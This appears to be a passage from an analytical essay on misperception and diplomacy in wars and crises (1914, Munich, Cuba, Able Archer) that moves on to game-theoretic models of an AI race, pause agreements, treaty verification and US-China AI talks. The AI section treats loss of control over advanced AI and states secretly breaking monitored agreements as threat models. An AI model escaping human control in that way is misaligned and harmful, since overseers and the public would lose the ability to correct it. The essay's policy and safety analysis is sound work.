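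Germany's behaviour is harder to interpret. Grey's warning that Britain might not stand aside reached Berlin on the night of 29 July, and within hours Bethmann Hollweg was urging Vienna to accept mediation, which suggests that his belief about Britain had mattered. But late the next day, as reports of Russian military preparations came in, he stopped pressing. Historians still argue over whether he had changed his mind or wanted Russia to take the blame for a war he had already accepted.

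Historians disagree about the origins of the First World War. Fritz Fischer argued in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) that German leaders knowingly risked a general war in pursuit of world power. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility among several governments whose leaders did not foresee the consequences of their decisions. If Fischer is right, the other powers could have achieved little by explaining themselves better to Berlin. Clark's account leaves more room for diplomacy to have helped.

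Jervis suspects that the misjudgements of intentions in July 1914 were not crucial. He thinks the Germans would probably have gone to war even if they had known they would have to fight Britain, France and Russia together. Britain may have misjudged Germany's aims, but a powerful, restless and suspicious Germany was a danger even if it did not seek to dominate Europe, and Britain could not safely let it win another European war.

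But Jervis also thinks the leaders would have made concessions to avoid the war if they had known it would last four terrible years. In that sense, misperception caused the First World War. Diplomats could hardly have corrected this mistake by talking to each other, because both sides had made it. Correcting it would not have ended the rivalry either, because expecting a terrible war gives governments a reason to avoid fighting but does not make their aims compatible.

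### Munich

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, hoped that Hitler would be satisfied once the Germans there were part of the Reich. He flew to Germany three times, and after the first meeting he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. At the second meeting he told Hitler that the Czechs had agreed to give up the territory. Hitler replied that this was no longer enough and demanded immediate occupation.

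The concession was large, but the concession test could hardly have produced a clearer result. Chamberlain nevertheless accepted most of the new demand at Munich. He changed course only after Germany occupied Prague, where few inhabitants were German, in March 1939. Verified information changed British behaviour but, as Powell argued, it made war more likely.

Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have gone to war much earlier, when the balance of forces favoured them and they might have won fairly quickly. If Hitler had understood them, he might have managed to fight on better terms. Either way they would have fought, because both sides preferred war to the concessions that peace required. Chamberlain's critics at home were right about Hitler's ambitions, but in Jervis's view they failed to see that only a war could stop him.

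Most historians accept that Hitler wanted much more than the Sudetenland. A. J. P. Taylor disagreed in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), which describes Hitler as an opportunist whom Western leaders misled by giving way so easily. Jervis notes that on almost any other view of Hitler, nobody could have deterred him. Some of Chamberlain's defenders say he was buying time to rearm, which would make Munich less of a misperception. Chamberlain's letter to his sister suggests he was at least partly deceived.

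Even in a conflict as objective as this one, better information would have helped Britain. Ministers argued in the 1930s about what would deter Hitler. Some thought a stable economy would impress him, and so wanted to limit military spending, while Churchill wanted a large army. Jervis complains that neither side tried as hard as it could have to find out how Hitler saw the matter.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

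In October 1962 an American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Jervis explains that the Americans were surprised partly because they had assumed the Soviet Union understood that the United States would not accept such weapons there. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had expected to finish the sites in secret and leave Kennedy no choice but to accept them.

Historians disagree about why Khrushchev took the risk of placing nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. He said he was protecting Cuba from an American invasion. Some historians think he wanted to offset the American lead in long-range missiles, or to strengthen his position in the dispute over Berlin. If he was mainly protecting Cuba, a believable American promise not to invade might have prevented the crisis. But his fear was not a simple misperception, since the United States had sponsored an invasion the year before and was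 still organising sabotage on the island.

On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade. Four days later Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and the next day he publicly asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey as well. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba. His brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would also go, but that this could not be part of a public deal. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October.

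Both sides therefore met concessions with concessions, and Kennedy ended the blockade in November, after the missiles had gone and Khrushchev had agreed to remove his bombers too. Because Castro would not let inspectors into Cuba, Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of their ships so the Americans could count them. The episode appears to pass the verification test but provides little evidence about misperception. The Americans saw the missiles leave rather than learning that they were harmless, and a government in an entirely objective conflict would also have relaxed after getting what it wanted.

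With full information, the American and Soviet governments would still have disagreed about Cuba, Berlin and the nuclear balance, but both strongly wanted to avoid nuclear war. In Jervis's terms this was close to a game of *chicken*, in which each side prefers even surrender to war. It ends in war only if somebody loses control of events, or if one side commits itself irrevocably, wrongly believing that the other will back down. Good communication can therefore be vital even between governments whose aims conflict.

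Both leaders also had trouble controlling their own forces. The US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation, and Jervis thinks this probably helped persuade Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous. But the submarines were carrying nuclear torpedoes, which the Americans did not know at the time, so the harassment might also have started a war.

Important messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for written messages, known as the *hotline*. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the hotline to explain that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two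 days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to the fighting. The hotline could prevent one government from misreading the other's actions, but it did not make them want the same outcome in the Middle East.

### Able Archer and the Reagan–Gorbachev talks

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which its staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and during the exercise the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

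It is still unclear how frightened Soviet leaders were during Able Archer. An American intelligence estimate of 1984 concluded that they did not expect an imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised the estimate and took the danger much more seriously. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles reached a conclusion close to that of the 1984 estimate. If he is right, the exercise is a poor example of a war that misperception nearly caused.

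Whatever happened in Moscow, the events of that autumn seem to have affected Ronald Reagan. He wrote in his diary in November that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that somebody ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. His administration had not generally thought this way. Jervis recalls that Richard Perle, who became an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, argued that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure of Soviet intentions, because it would only have wasted money if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful. Perle left out the possibility that a peaceful but nervous Soviet Union would respond to the build-up.

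Reagan gave a conciliatory speech in January 1984, but Soviet leaders had little reason to believe it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power the next year, met similar disbelief from the Americans. In August 1985 he stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but American officials dismissed the gesture as propaganda and continued testing. Their refusal is better explained by their belief that the Soviet Union gave up very little by pausing, and by their own reasons for wanting to continue nuclear testing. The concession test would instead suggest that the United States was the party with hostile aims.

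At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating most or all of their nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's missile defence plan. Reagan offered to share the technology. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously when the United States would not even share dairy equipment. The following February he agreed to negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles, and the treaty of December 1987 provided for inspections. A year later he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million men, without asking for anything in return.

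Scholars explain this change differently. Some credit American pressure, some credit Gorbachev's ideas and the trust he and Reagan built, and some think the Soviet economy could no longer support the rivalry. The result of the full-information test depends on the date. In 1983 the two governments would still have disagreed about Eastern Europe, Afghanistan and missile defence, however well they understood each other. By 1989 Gorbachev was no longer willing to use force to keep Eastern Europe communist, so a large part of the conflict ended because one side had changed its aims. The talks may have helped by convincing him that the West would not exploit Soviet weakness, but they can hardly have caused that weakness.

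### When countries at war negotiate

Four famous crises cannot show how often talking works. For *Words of War* (2025), Eric Min collected data on negotiations in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found 189 periods of negotiation, about a quarter of which ended the war. The states were negotiating on only 17 per cent of the days they were at war.

Governments at war talk so little partly because each side fears looking weak. In 1965 the American ambassador in Saigon warned that eagerness to negotiate might encourage the communists to fight harder. A North Vietnamese ambassador later said that his government had refused to talk because the Americans had taken its interest in talks as weakness and escalated the war. Two governments may therefore both be willing to talk while each waits for the other to ask.

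Min argues that outside pressure makes this fear less important, because a government can say it is talking only to please the mediators. He uses 1945 as a dividing line because the United Nations and other bodies have made it much easier to pressure belligerents since then. He also measures how one-sided the fighting had been over the previous sixty days. The last two rows of the table show the effect of a one-unit increase in that measure.

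| | Wars before 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of war with talks | 11% | 28% |
| Talks that outsiders brought about | 23% | 67% |
| Change in the chance that talks begin | +15% | No clear effect |
| Change in the chance that talks end the war | +27% | +122% |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 18 to 316 per cent, but the general pattern is clear enough. Before 1945, governments mostly waited to negotiate until the fighting had shown who was winning. Russia, for example, began talks with Japan in 1905, when their war was 95 per cent over, and the two sides soon agreed on terms. In the Falklands War of 1982, by contrast, an American mediator was at work within three days of the Argentine invasion, and neither of the first two rounds of talks produced an agreement.

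A war was about twelve times as likely to end by the next day when the belligerents were holding talks they had arranged themselves as when they were not talking, and about three times as likely when outsiders had arranged the talks. Governments that ask for talks have often already decided to settle, so the higher figure probably reflects many deals that were close anyway. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the belligerents' own talks were four times as effective.

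Mediators might also do worse because they choose the hardest wars. Min tested this with records of 151 outside attempts after 1945 to start or assist talks. Half of the attempts came in the first third of a war, and he found no sign that mediators preferred wars over especially important issues or wars that had already seen many battles. This is some evidence against the explanation, though a war can be hard to settle for reasons other than its issues or the number of battles fought.

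These results fit the view that private information prolongs disputes. If belligerents could simply tell each other how strong they were, they would not need a one-sided battle before serious talks. The results also count against *ripeness theory*, associated with the political scientist I. William Zartman, which says that the best time for talks is a painful stalemate. Min finds that talks are more likely to succeed when one side has been clearly winning. But he measures battlefield events rather than leaders' beliefs, so he cannot show that false beliefs caused these wars or that true ones ended them.

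### When talks are used to stall

Min calls a negotiation *insincere* if at least one side takes part for a purpose other than reaching agreement. The same governments can be sincere one year and insincere the next. In July 1919, envoys from Poland and Soviet Russia met and failed to agree. Both wanted to meet again in August, secretly, under cover of Red Cross prisoner exchanges, which suggests that they were sincerely looking for a compromise. In August 1920, the two governments held talks in Minsk as the battle for Warsaw began. Both wanted to see who would win the battle, so both made demands they expected the other to refuse.

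Researchers can rarely observe insincerity directly, so Min looks for its effects. Talks that the belligerents arranged themselves were associated with 43 per cent fewer battles, and talks arranged by outsiders with only 6 per cent fewer. Less fighting is useful to a government that wants peace, but also to one that needs time to bring up troops.

Min then compared the sixty days before each failed negotiation with the sixty days after it. On average, the fighting shifted in favour of the side that had been attacked, most strongly after the first failed talks of a war. The attacker has usually prepared in advance, so a pause helps the defender catch up. Min repeated the analysis with negotiations at randomly chosen dates and found no such shift, so time alone is less likely to explain the result.

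In the Falklands War, Margaret Thatcher feared that Argentina would drag out the talks until Britain could no longer use force. But Britain, which had been attacked, was moving its ships across the Atlantic during the talks. An attacker can also benefit from delay. In 1849 a French envoy negotiated with the Roman Republic while French reinforcements arrived. The French commander then rejected the envoy's agreement and besieged Rome.

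The average shift does not prove that the defenders were stalling, because a government may negotiate honestly, fail, and still be better prepared when the fighting resumes. But the motive makes little difference to the side that loses from delay. This may be why Ukraine refused Russia's call for talks and a ceasefire in October 2022, when it feared that Russia would use the time to conscript soldiers and resupply its army.

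### What diplomats and leaders infer

The quantitative work on wars provides little evidence about the effects of talks beforehand. Robert Trager studied these effects in *Diplomacy* (2017) with British records from 1855 to July 1914, drawing on the Confidential Print, papers the Foreign Office printed for officials. One of his datasets covers the inferences British officials drew about the intentions of other European great powers, and another covers demands, offers and assurances. He uses them to examine how much officials' beliefs came from conversation and how much from other sources, such as troop movements.

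According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-16* (2019), a set of reviews of Trager's book, he particularly emphasizes exchanges that require no sacrifice, such as a private discussion between two foreign ministers. He also finds that officials drew similar kinds of inference in crises and in quieter times. These findings are evidence that governments learn from talk, or at least think they do. But the records come from one government, and officials may have drawn the wrong conclusions from conversations, so the records are better evidence that talk changed beliefs than that it made them more accurate.

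In *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), Marcus Holmes argues that people who meet in person can sense each other's intentions because the brain automatically simulates the expressions and movements it sees. If he is right, a summit can convey sincerity in a way that a letter cannot. However, neuroscientists disagree about how much this simulation tells people about others' intentions. Bond and DePaulo's (2006) review of experiments on lying found that people told truth from lies only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Diplomats may do better over several long meetings, but their counterparts are practised at hiding things.

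In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo compared British judgements of Nazi Germany with those the Carter and Reagan administrations made of the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions and on information that fitted their existing beliefs. Intelligence agencies paid more attention to military capabilities, so they and their leaders could judge the same rival differently.

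Chamberlain trusted the impression he formed of Hitler when they met, and he was wrong. Reagan also trusted his impression of Gorbachev from meeting him and seems to have been right, but he could also watch what Gorbachev did over several years. Being right is not always a sign of better reasoning. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, judged him accurately and explained his view by saying that he knew the Germans better than the military departments did. Jervis doubts that Vansittart had more evidence or better arguments than the officials who disagreed with him.

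### How much conflict to blame on misperception

No available evidence supports a figure for the share of conflicts that misperception causes. Jervis thinks serious misperceptions almost always accompany war. But if 95 out of 100 wars involved serious misperceptions, the number that accurate beliefs would have prevented could still be anything from 0 to 95. Some wars do not depend on a mistake. A state may fight knowing it will probably lose, because surrender would be almost as bad as defeat or because it wants other rivals to see that it will resist.

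Comparing wars with peaceful disputes would help show whether misperception causes war, but historians study wars much more. Jervis suspects that friendly relations between states depend more on routine than on accurate beliefs, so misperception may be common in peacetime too. If, for example, governments seriously misjudged each other in 95 per cent of disputes that led to war and 90 per cent of those that did not, a historian who found a misperception before a war would learn almost nothing about the war's cause.

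A credible estimate would need a sample that includes disputes that ended quietly, records from both governments, and some way of judging what each would have done with accurate beliefs. Min's data cover only wars, and Trager's inferences come from only one side. Judging what governments would have done would be hard even with complete archives, since historians have studied July 1914 for more than a century and still disagree about what Germany wanted.

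## What models of an AI race imply about talking

An *AI race* is a competition between states or firms to be the first to build a much more capable AI system. Most formal models of such races concern *superintelligence*, a system, not yet built, that would far outdo people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers have no archives that might show what the parties would have done with better information, so they assume what each side wants and work out how it would behave. They disagree about what talks could achieve, mainly because they assume different payoffs.

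### When only the lead counts

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side chooses how much effort to put into *alignment*, which means making AI systems do what people intend, and this effort slows the growth of capability. Each side's security is

own capability − ψ × the rival's capability,

where ψ measures how much it minds the rival's progress. A side that slows down loses security whatever its rival does, so both reduce alignment to the lowest level they can get away with.

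Suppose careful development gives a side a capability of 2 and racing gives it 3. If ψ is 0.5, each side gets 1 when both are careful and 1.5 when both race. Both are better off racing, so there is no dilemma. The formula produces a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1, meaning each side minds its rival's progress more than it values its own. If ψ is 2, for example, each side gets −2 when both are careful and −3 when both race.

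A shared danger can also make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side that races imposes an expected harm of *h* on both. With ψ at 0.5, each side still gains by racing if *h* is below 1, but both would prefer joint restraint if *h* is above 0.25. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *h* is between 0.25 and 1. Above 1, neither side would race, even if its rival did. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma may therefore depend on the size of this harm. Catalini and colleagues discuss the danger but leave it out of their formula, because they think states fear defeat now and misaligned AI only later.

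### When losing control counts too

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the danger of losing control of an AI system in the payoffs. Each of two states either races or pauses. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the advantage of winning. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly and without that danger, so "pausing" here is closer to very careful development than to a ban.

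Suppose the two states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. With one of the paper's settings for technological uncertainty, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time. The equations then give a state these average payoffs:

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **It races alone** | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
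| **It pauses alone** | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| **Both race** | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When the harm from losing control is below about 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game. Above that, each does better to pause whatever the other does. If the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, perhaps because the winner shares some of the benefits, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

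The harm from losing control also affects how much a state must trust its rival before it will pause. When that harm is set at 2, a state will pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to do the same. The threshold falls to 31 per cent when the harm is 4, and to 13 per cent when it is 6. Two governments that come to take the danger more seriously can therefore cooperate with less trust than before.

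The results are sensitive to how much speed a state gains by being reckless. If technological uncertainty doubles, a state that races alone wins 68 per cent of the time instead of 82, and the cost above which both states pause regardless falls from 8.9 to 2.2.

One state may also be so far ahead that it would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice. If both put the harm from losing control at 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races because racing is its only good chance of winning. Reassuring the leader would achieve nothing. The laggard would pause only if it put the harm from losing control above about 3.7, or if it had less to lose by coming second.

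### Would a state race against a rival that held back?

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that even people who want the United States to race should prefer an agreement. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and want above all to survive. Under those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack a US superintelligence project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions.

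Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even inspections that are far from perfect could give it enough confidence to hold back. This result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that was confident it could control the system, and eager to use it against its rival, might put that payoff at 12, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

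They also give an example in which a state that fears the technology builds it anyway. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it develops superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will develop it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China developing it to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, although the United States would have learned nothing new about the technology.

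Whether both sides stay in an agreement depends on how much they value winning the race as well as on the danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that devices built into AI chips would help to verify. It estimates that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in such an agreement if they value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power and have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning by defecting first.

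Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the existing balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5 and losing is worth 0. If a government that defects has a 75 per cent chance of winning and there is no danger of catastrophe, defecting is worth 1.125 on average. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe brings that below 1 if catastrophe is somewhat worse than losing, at about −0.13 or below. But if winning is worth 3, the same chance deters defection only if catastrophe is worth less than about −10. A government that expects the winner to rule the world will therefore need much stronger evidence of danger to be deterred than one that expects the winner to gain a few years' lead.

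*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. In its model, states race despite expecting a net loss, because coming second would be worse. But states can also race at an expected loss in an assurance game. In the model by Roussel and his co-authors, when the harm from losing control is set at 4, a state that expects its rival to race gets −0.18 by racing and would get −0.31 by pausing alone. The same state would keep to a pause if it trusted its rival to do so.

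### Talking about the danger

Most of the talks that game theorists study concern what the other side wants or will do. Talks about AI risk can also change what each side thinks is good for itself. If two governments both rate the harm from losing control at 1 and later learn that it is 4, they move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, although neither has learned anything about the other. Their earlier conflict counts as subjective only if the full-information test covers facts about the technology as well as facts about the rival. The same difficulty arose in classifying the conflict of 1914, when leaders on both sides expected a short war.

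Researchers can test AI systems before anyone builds a superintelligence, and each side can repeat the other's tests, whereas nobody could have shown the leaders of 1914 the war that was coming. Without such tests, a warning may not be credible. A state that puts the harm from losing control at only 1 gets a payoff of 0.57 if its rival pauses and 0.28 if both race, so it gains by frightening the rival into pausing. The rival should therefore discount alarming claims unless its own scientists have reproduced the experiments behind them.

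It may not help to convince only one side. Suppose B now puts the harm from losing control at 4, while A still puts it at 1. A races whatever B does, and if B knows this, it races too. If B put the harm at 10, it would pause, but A would still race. A government that is worried about the technology therefore has good reason to share its evidence with its rival, even if it would normally keep such research secret. Honest research could also show less danger than people had feared, which would make racing more attractive.

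Evidence that AI is dangerous may not be enough to stop a race if the danger would remain after everyone stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that decide how far to develop a dangerous technology. In one version, passing a threshold leaves a permanent chance of collapse, and stopping gives up further profits without removing the risk. Firms in that case hold back only if further development would raise the risk fast enough, so a severe but constant risk does not stop them. The article also finds that if firms doubt their rivals' rationality, a ruinous race may occur in every equilibrium. Talks between technical staff might help with both problems by showing each firm how much the next step would add to the risk and that its rivals understand this.

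### When rivals know how close they are

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), gave an early reason to doubt that rivals in an arms race should correct each other's misperceptions by revealing how far they have got. In its model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, lists three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. *Racing to the Precipice* found that more knowledge generally makes disaster more likely.

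For example, suppose two teams each have a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each thinks losing without a disaster is no better than a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because a higher level would let its rival overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The chance of disaster is therefore 90 per cent with a lead of 0.1 and 20 per cent with a lead of 0.8. The average lead is one third, so disclosure raises the average risk from 50 to 67 per cent. But disclosure lowers the risk when the lead is above 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races.

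*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that disclosure can either increase or reduce risk-taking, because close rivals learn that they must take risks to win and distant rivals learn that they need not. Which effect is larger depends partly on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning.

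Disclosing even accurate information about progress could do harm if two AI rivals are nearly level, but it could help if the leader wrongly believes its rival is close behind. Neither side knows which case applies until they have disclosed the information. Rivals may do better to begin by sharing what they have learned about AI's dangers and how to reduce them, which reveals less about who is ahead.

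Under an agreement to hold back, each side needs to know that the other is complying, but not necessarily how capable the other's best system is. For example, inspectors might report only that no training run had exceeded an agreed size. In practice they would probably learn more than that, a problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control.

### Five conditions for cooperation among developers

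*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make companies competing to develop AI more likely to cooperate on safety. The conditions are that a company trusts the others to cooperate, would gain a lot if everyone did, would lose little if it alone did, would gain little by exploiting the others, and would do badly if nobody cooperated.

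Four of these conditions are payoffs, and they determine how much of the fifth, trust, is needed. In the safety-testing example, a company complies only if it thinks the probability that its rival will comply is above two thirds. Changing any one of the four payoffs by 0.5 in the direction that Askell and her co-authors recommend lowers this threshold to a half. Insurance that halves the loss of a company that complies alone has this effect, and so does evidence that the whole industry would suffer if both companies cut corners.

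Their advice includes working together on shared research problems and correcting mistaken beliefs about the chances of cooperation. Companies that discuss only their good intentions address only trust, and trust is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How long an agreement can last

Verification may keep two states in an agreement even when each would gain by cheating undetected. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a type of advanced AI chip) would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research, because better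 methods can produce a more capable system from the same number of calculations. Scher and colleagues admit that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries would voluntarily keep such a pause. The leader starts six months ahead. If it stopped while its rival continued, the rival would need twelve months to catch up, because at first it learns mostly from the leader's discoveries and has less to copy as it gets closer. The leader therefore has twelve months to discover a secret project and respond. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project that starts later goes faster. One that started a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would take only 5.7.

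In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, and 1 if the other finds out and restarts its own project. Without monitoring, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

At the start, a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret project in time is enough to deter cheating. Cheating then brings 1 about a third of the time and 3.2 otherwise, an average of 2.5, which is no better than complying. Monitoring at this level costs each country 0.86, so the agreement is worth 1.64 to each and both prefer it to a race. As the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors have to find secret projects faster, which costs more. The agreement is worth only 1.04 after 18 months and would be worth 0.70 after 24 months, when both countries would rather race.

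The table shows how long the agreement can last under different assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| It takes one month to restart after a finding | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
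| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The rival has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

This is an unusual commitment problem. In Powell's examples, one side expects the balance of power to shift against it. Here the visible gap in capability stays the same, but each side's ability to cheat quickly grows. Better relations between the two governments would not slow that growth, but cheaper inspections and a faster response would offset some of it.

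Governments still need to talk even when monitoring is enough to deter cheating, because racing remains an equilibrium. Inspections in effect turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the two governments still have to convince each other that they will comply. They may also need to meet again before the original terms stop working, even if neither has broken them.

Gan also finds that greater danger can make an agreement harder to keep. The agreement works only if the leader would restart its own programme when it catches its rival breaking it. In one calculation, he takes the risks from the scenario behind many of his other figures, in which development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would rather let the rival advance alone than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not believable. After about six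 months of safety research, racing is less dangerous and the threat becomes believable, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. In the model of Roussel and his co-authors, greater danger always makes pausing more attractive. The results differ because Gan's agreement depends on a threat to race, which is less believable when racing is more dangerous.

### How to leave

A government may hesitate to sign an agreement that it cannot leave, but its partners may hesitate if it can leave easily. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment deal with this problem. None of the treaties surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it is no longer needed. They mostly set out how a single state may withdraw. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in this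 way in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many other members do not recognise that withdrawal.

Limits on AI will probably need rules for ending them, since most people who propose such limits want development to resume once it is safe. A fixed date is easy to verify but may arrive before development is safe. Proof that researchers can control advanced systems would be a better test, but governments could argue for years over whether such proof existed. Companies that want to resume would also try to satisfy the wording of any test rather than its purpose.

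Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose that period partly because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took around four months. If no outside state could build advanced AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

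A known end date weakens an agreement for the same reason that a known last round weakens cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Finke notes that developers who expect the limits to end could spend the final months preparing to expand. Five years is also much longer than any period in Gan's table, so the parties would need cheaper monitoring or better terms than in his example. An open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating because the other side can start to respond the day it receives notice.

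### What researchers have checked

Few of the numbers in these models come from observation. The 15 per cent risk that Roussel and his co-authors use draws on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters of this size. These are opinions about a technology that does not yet exist. The model's results also depend on how much danger a pause would remove, and Roussel and his co-authors simply assume that a state that pauses runs no risk of losing control.

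Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising, citing open letters, polls and new government institutes. These are reasonable evidence that more people are worried, but they don't show how much military or economic advantage a government would give up to reduce the danger.

Gan took his figures for the length of the race, the follower's delay and the danger mostly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he says he has no evidence for the values he gives to survival and control. The six-month lead is easier to compare with data, since Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Gan also assumes that a rival gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a paused leader. If that advantage instead goes to whoever reaches the most advanced system first, the follower in his main example would not win by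 cheating at the start of the pause, because the leader would restart on schedule and still get there first.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Their position in the race and their rivals' actions affected their choices, but their general willingness to take risks did not predict what they chose. They chose unsafe development less often when the risk to themselves was high, but they still sometimes chose it. This supports the models' result that both danger and rivalry matter. It also suggests that a player who understands the danger may still take risks after falling behind. But the experiment can't show how a government would weigh a danger to its whole population.

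*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes doubts about how much the winner would gain. Some analysts expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate the world. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others think spies would soon erase any lead. If they are right, *W* is well below 1 and restraint is easier than the more alarming models suggest. Governments could also disagree about who is ahead, because AI capability is much harder to measure than the size of a missile arsenal.

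Rendall and colleagues also question whether both sides are racing. They find that American politicians and executives often describe a race with China, but that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. If so, some of the current competition may rest on a misperception of China's aims, which the two governments could discuss even if they disagreed about the technology's dangers.

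## The United States and China on AI safety

The United States and China began official talks on AI in 2024, let them lapse, and started again in 2026. By November 2026 they had agreed to warn each other about serious AI accidents, and the United States was tightening its limits on the chips that Chinese companies can use. The two governments clearly share some goals and have others that are incompatible, but it is harder to say which issues involve which.

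### Geneva and Lima

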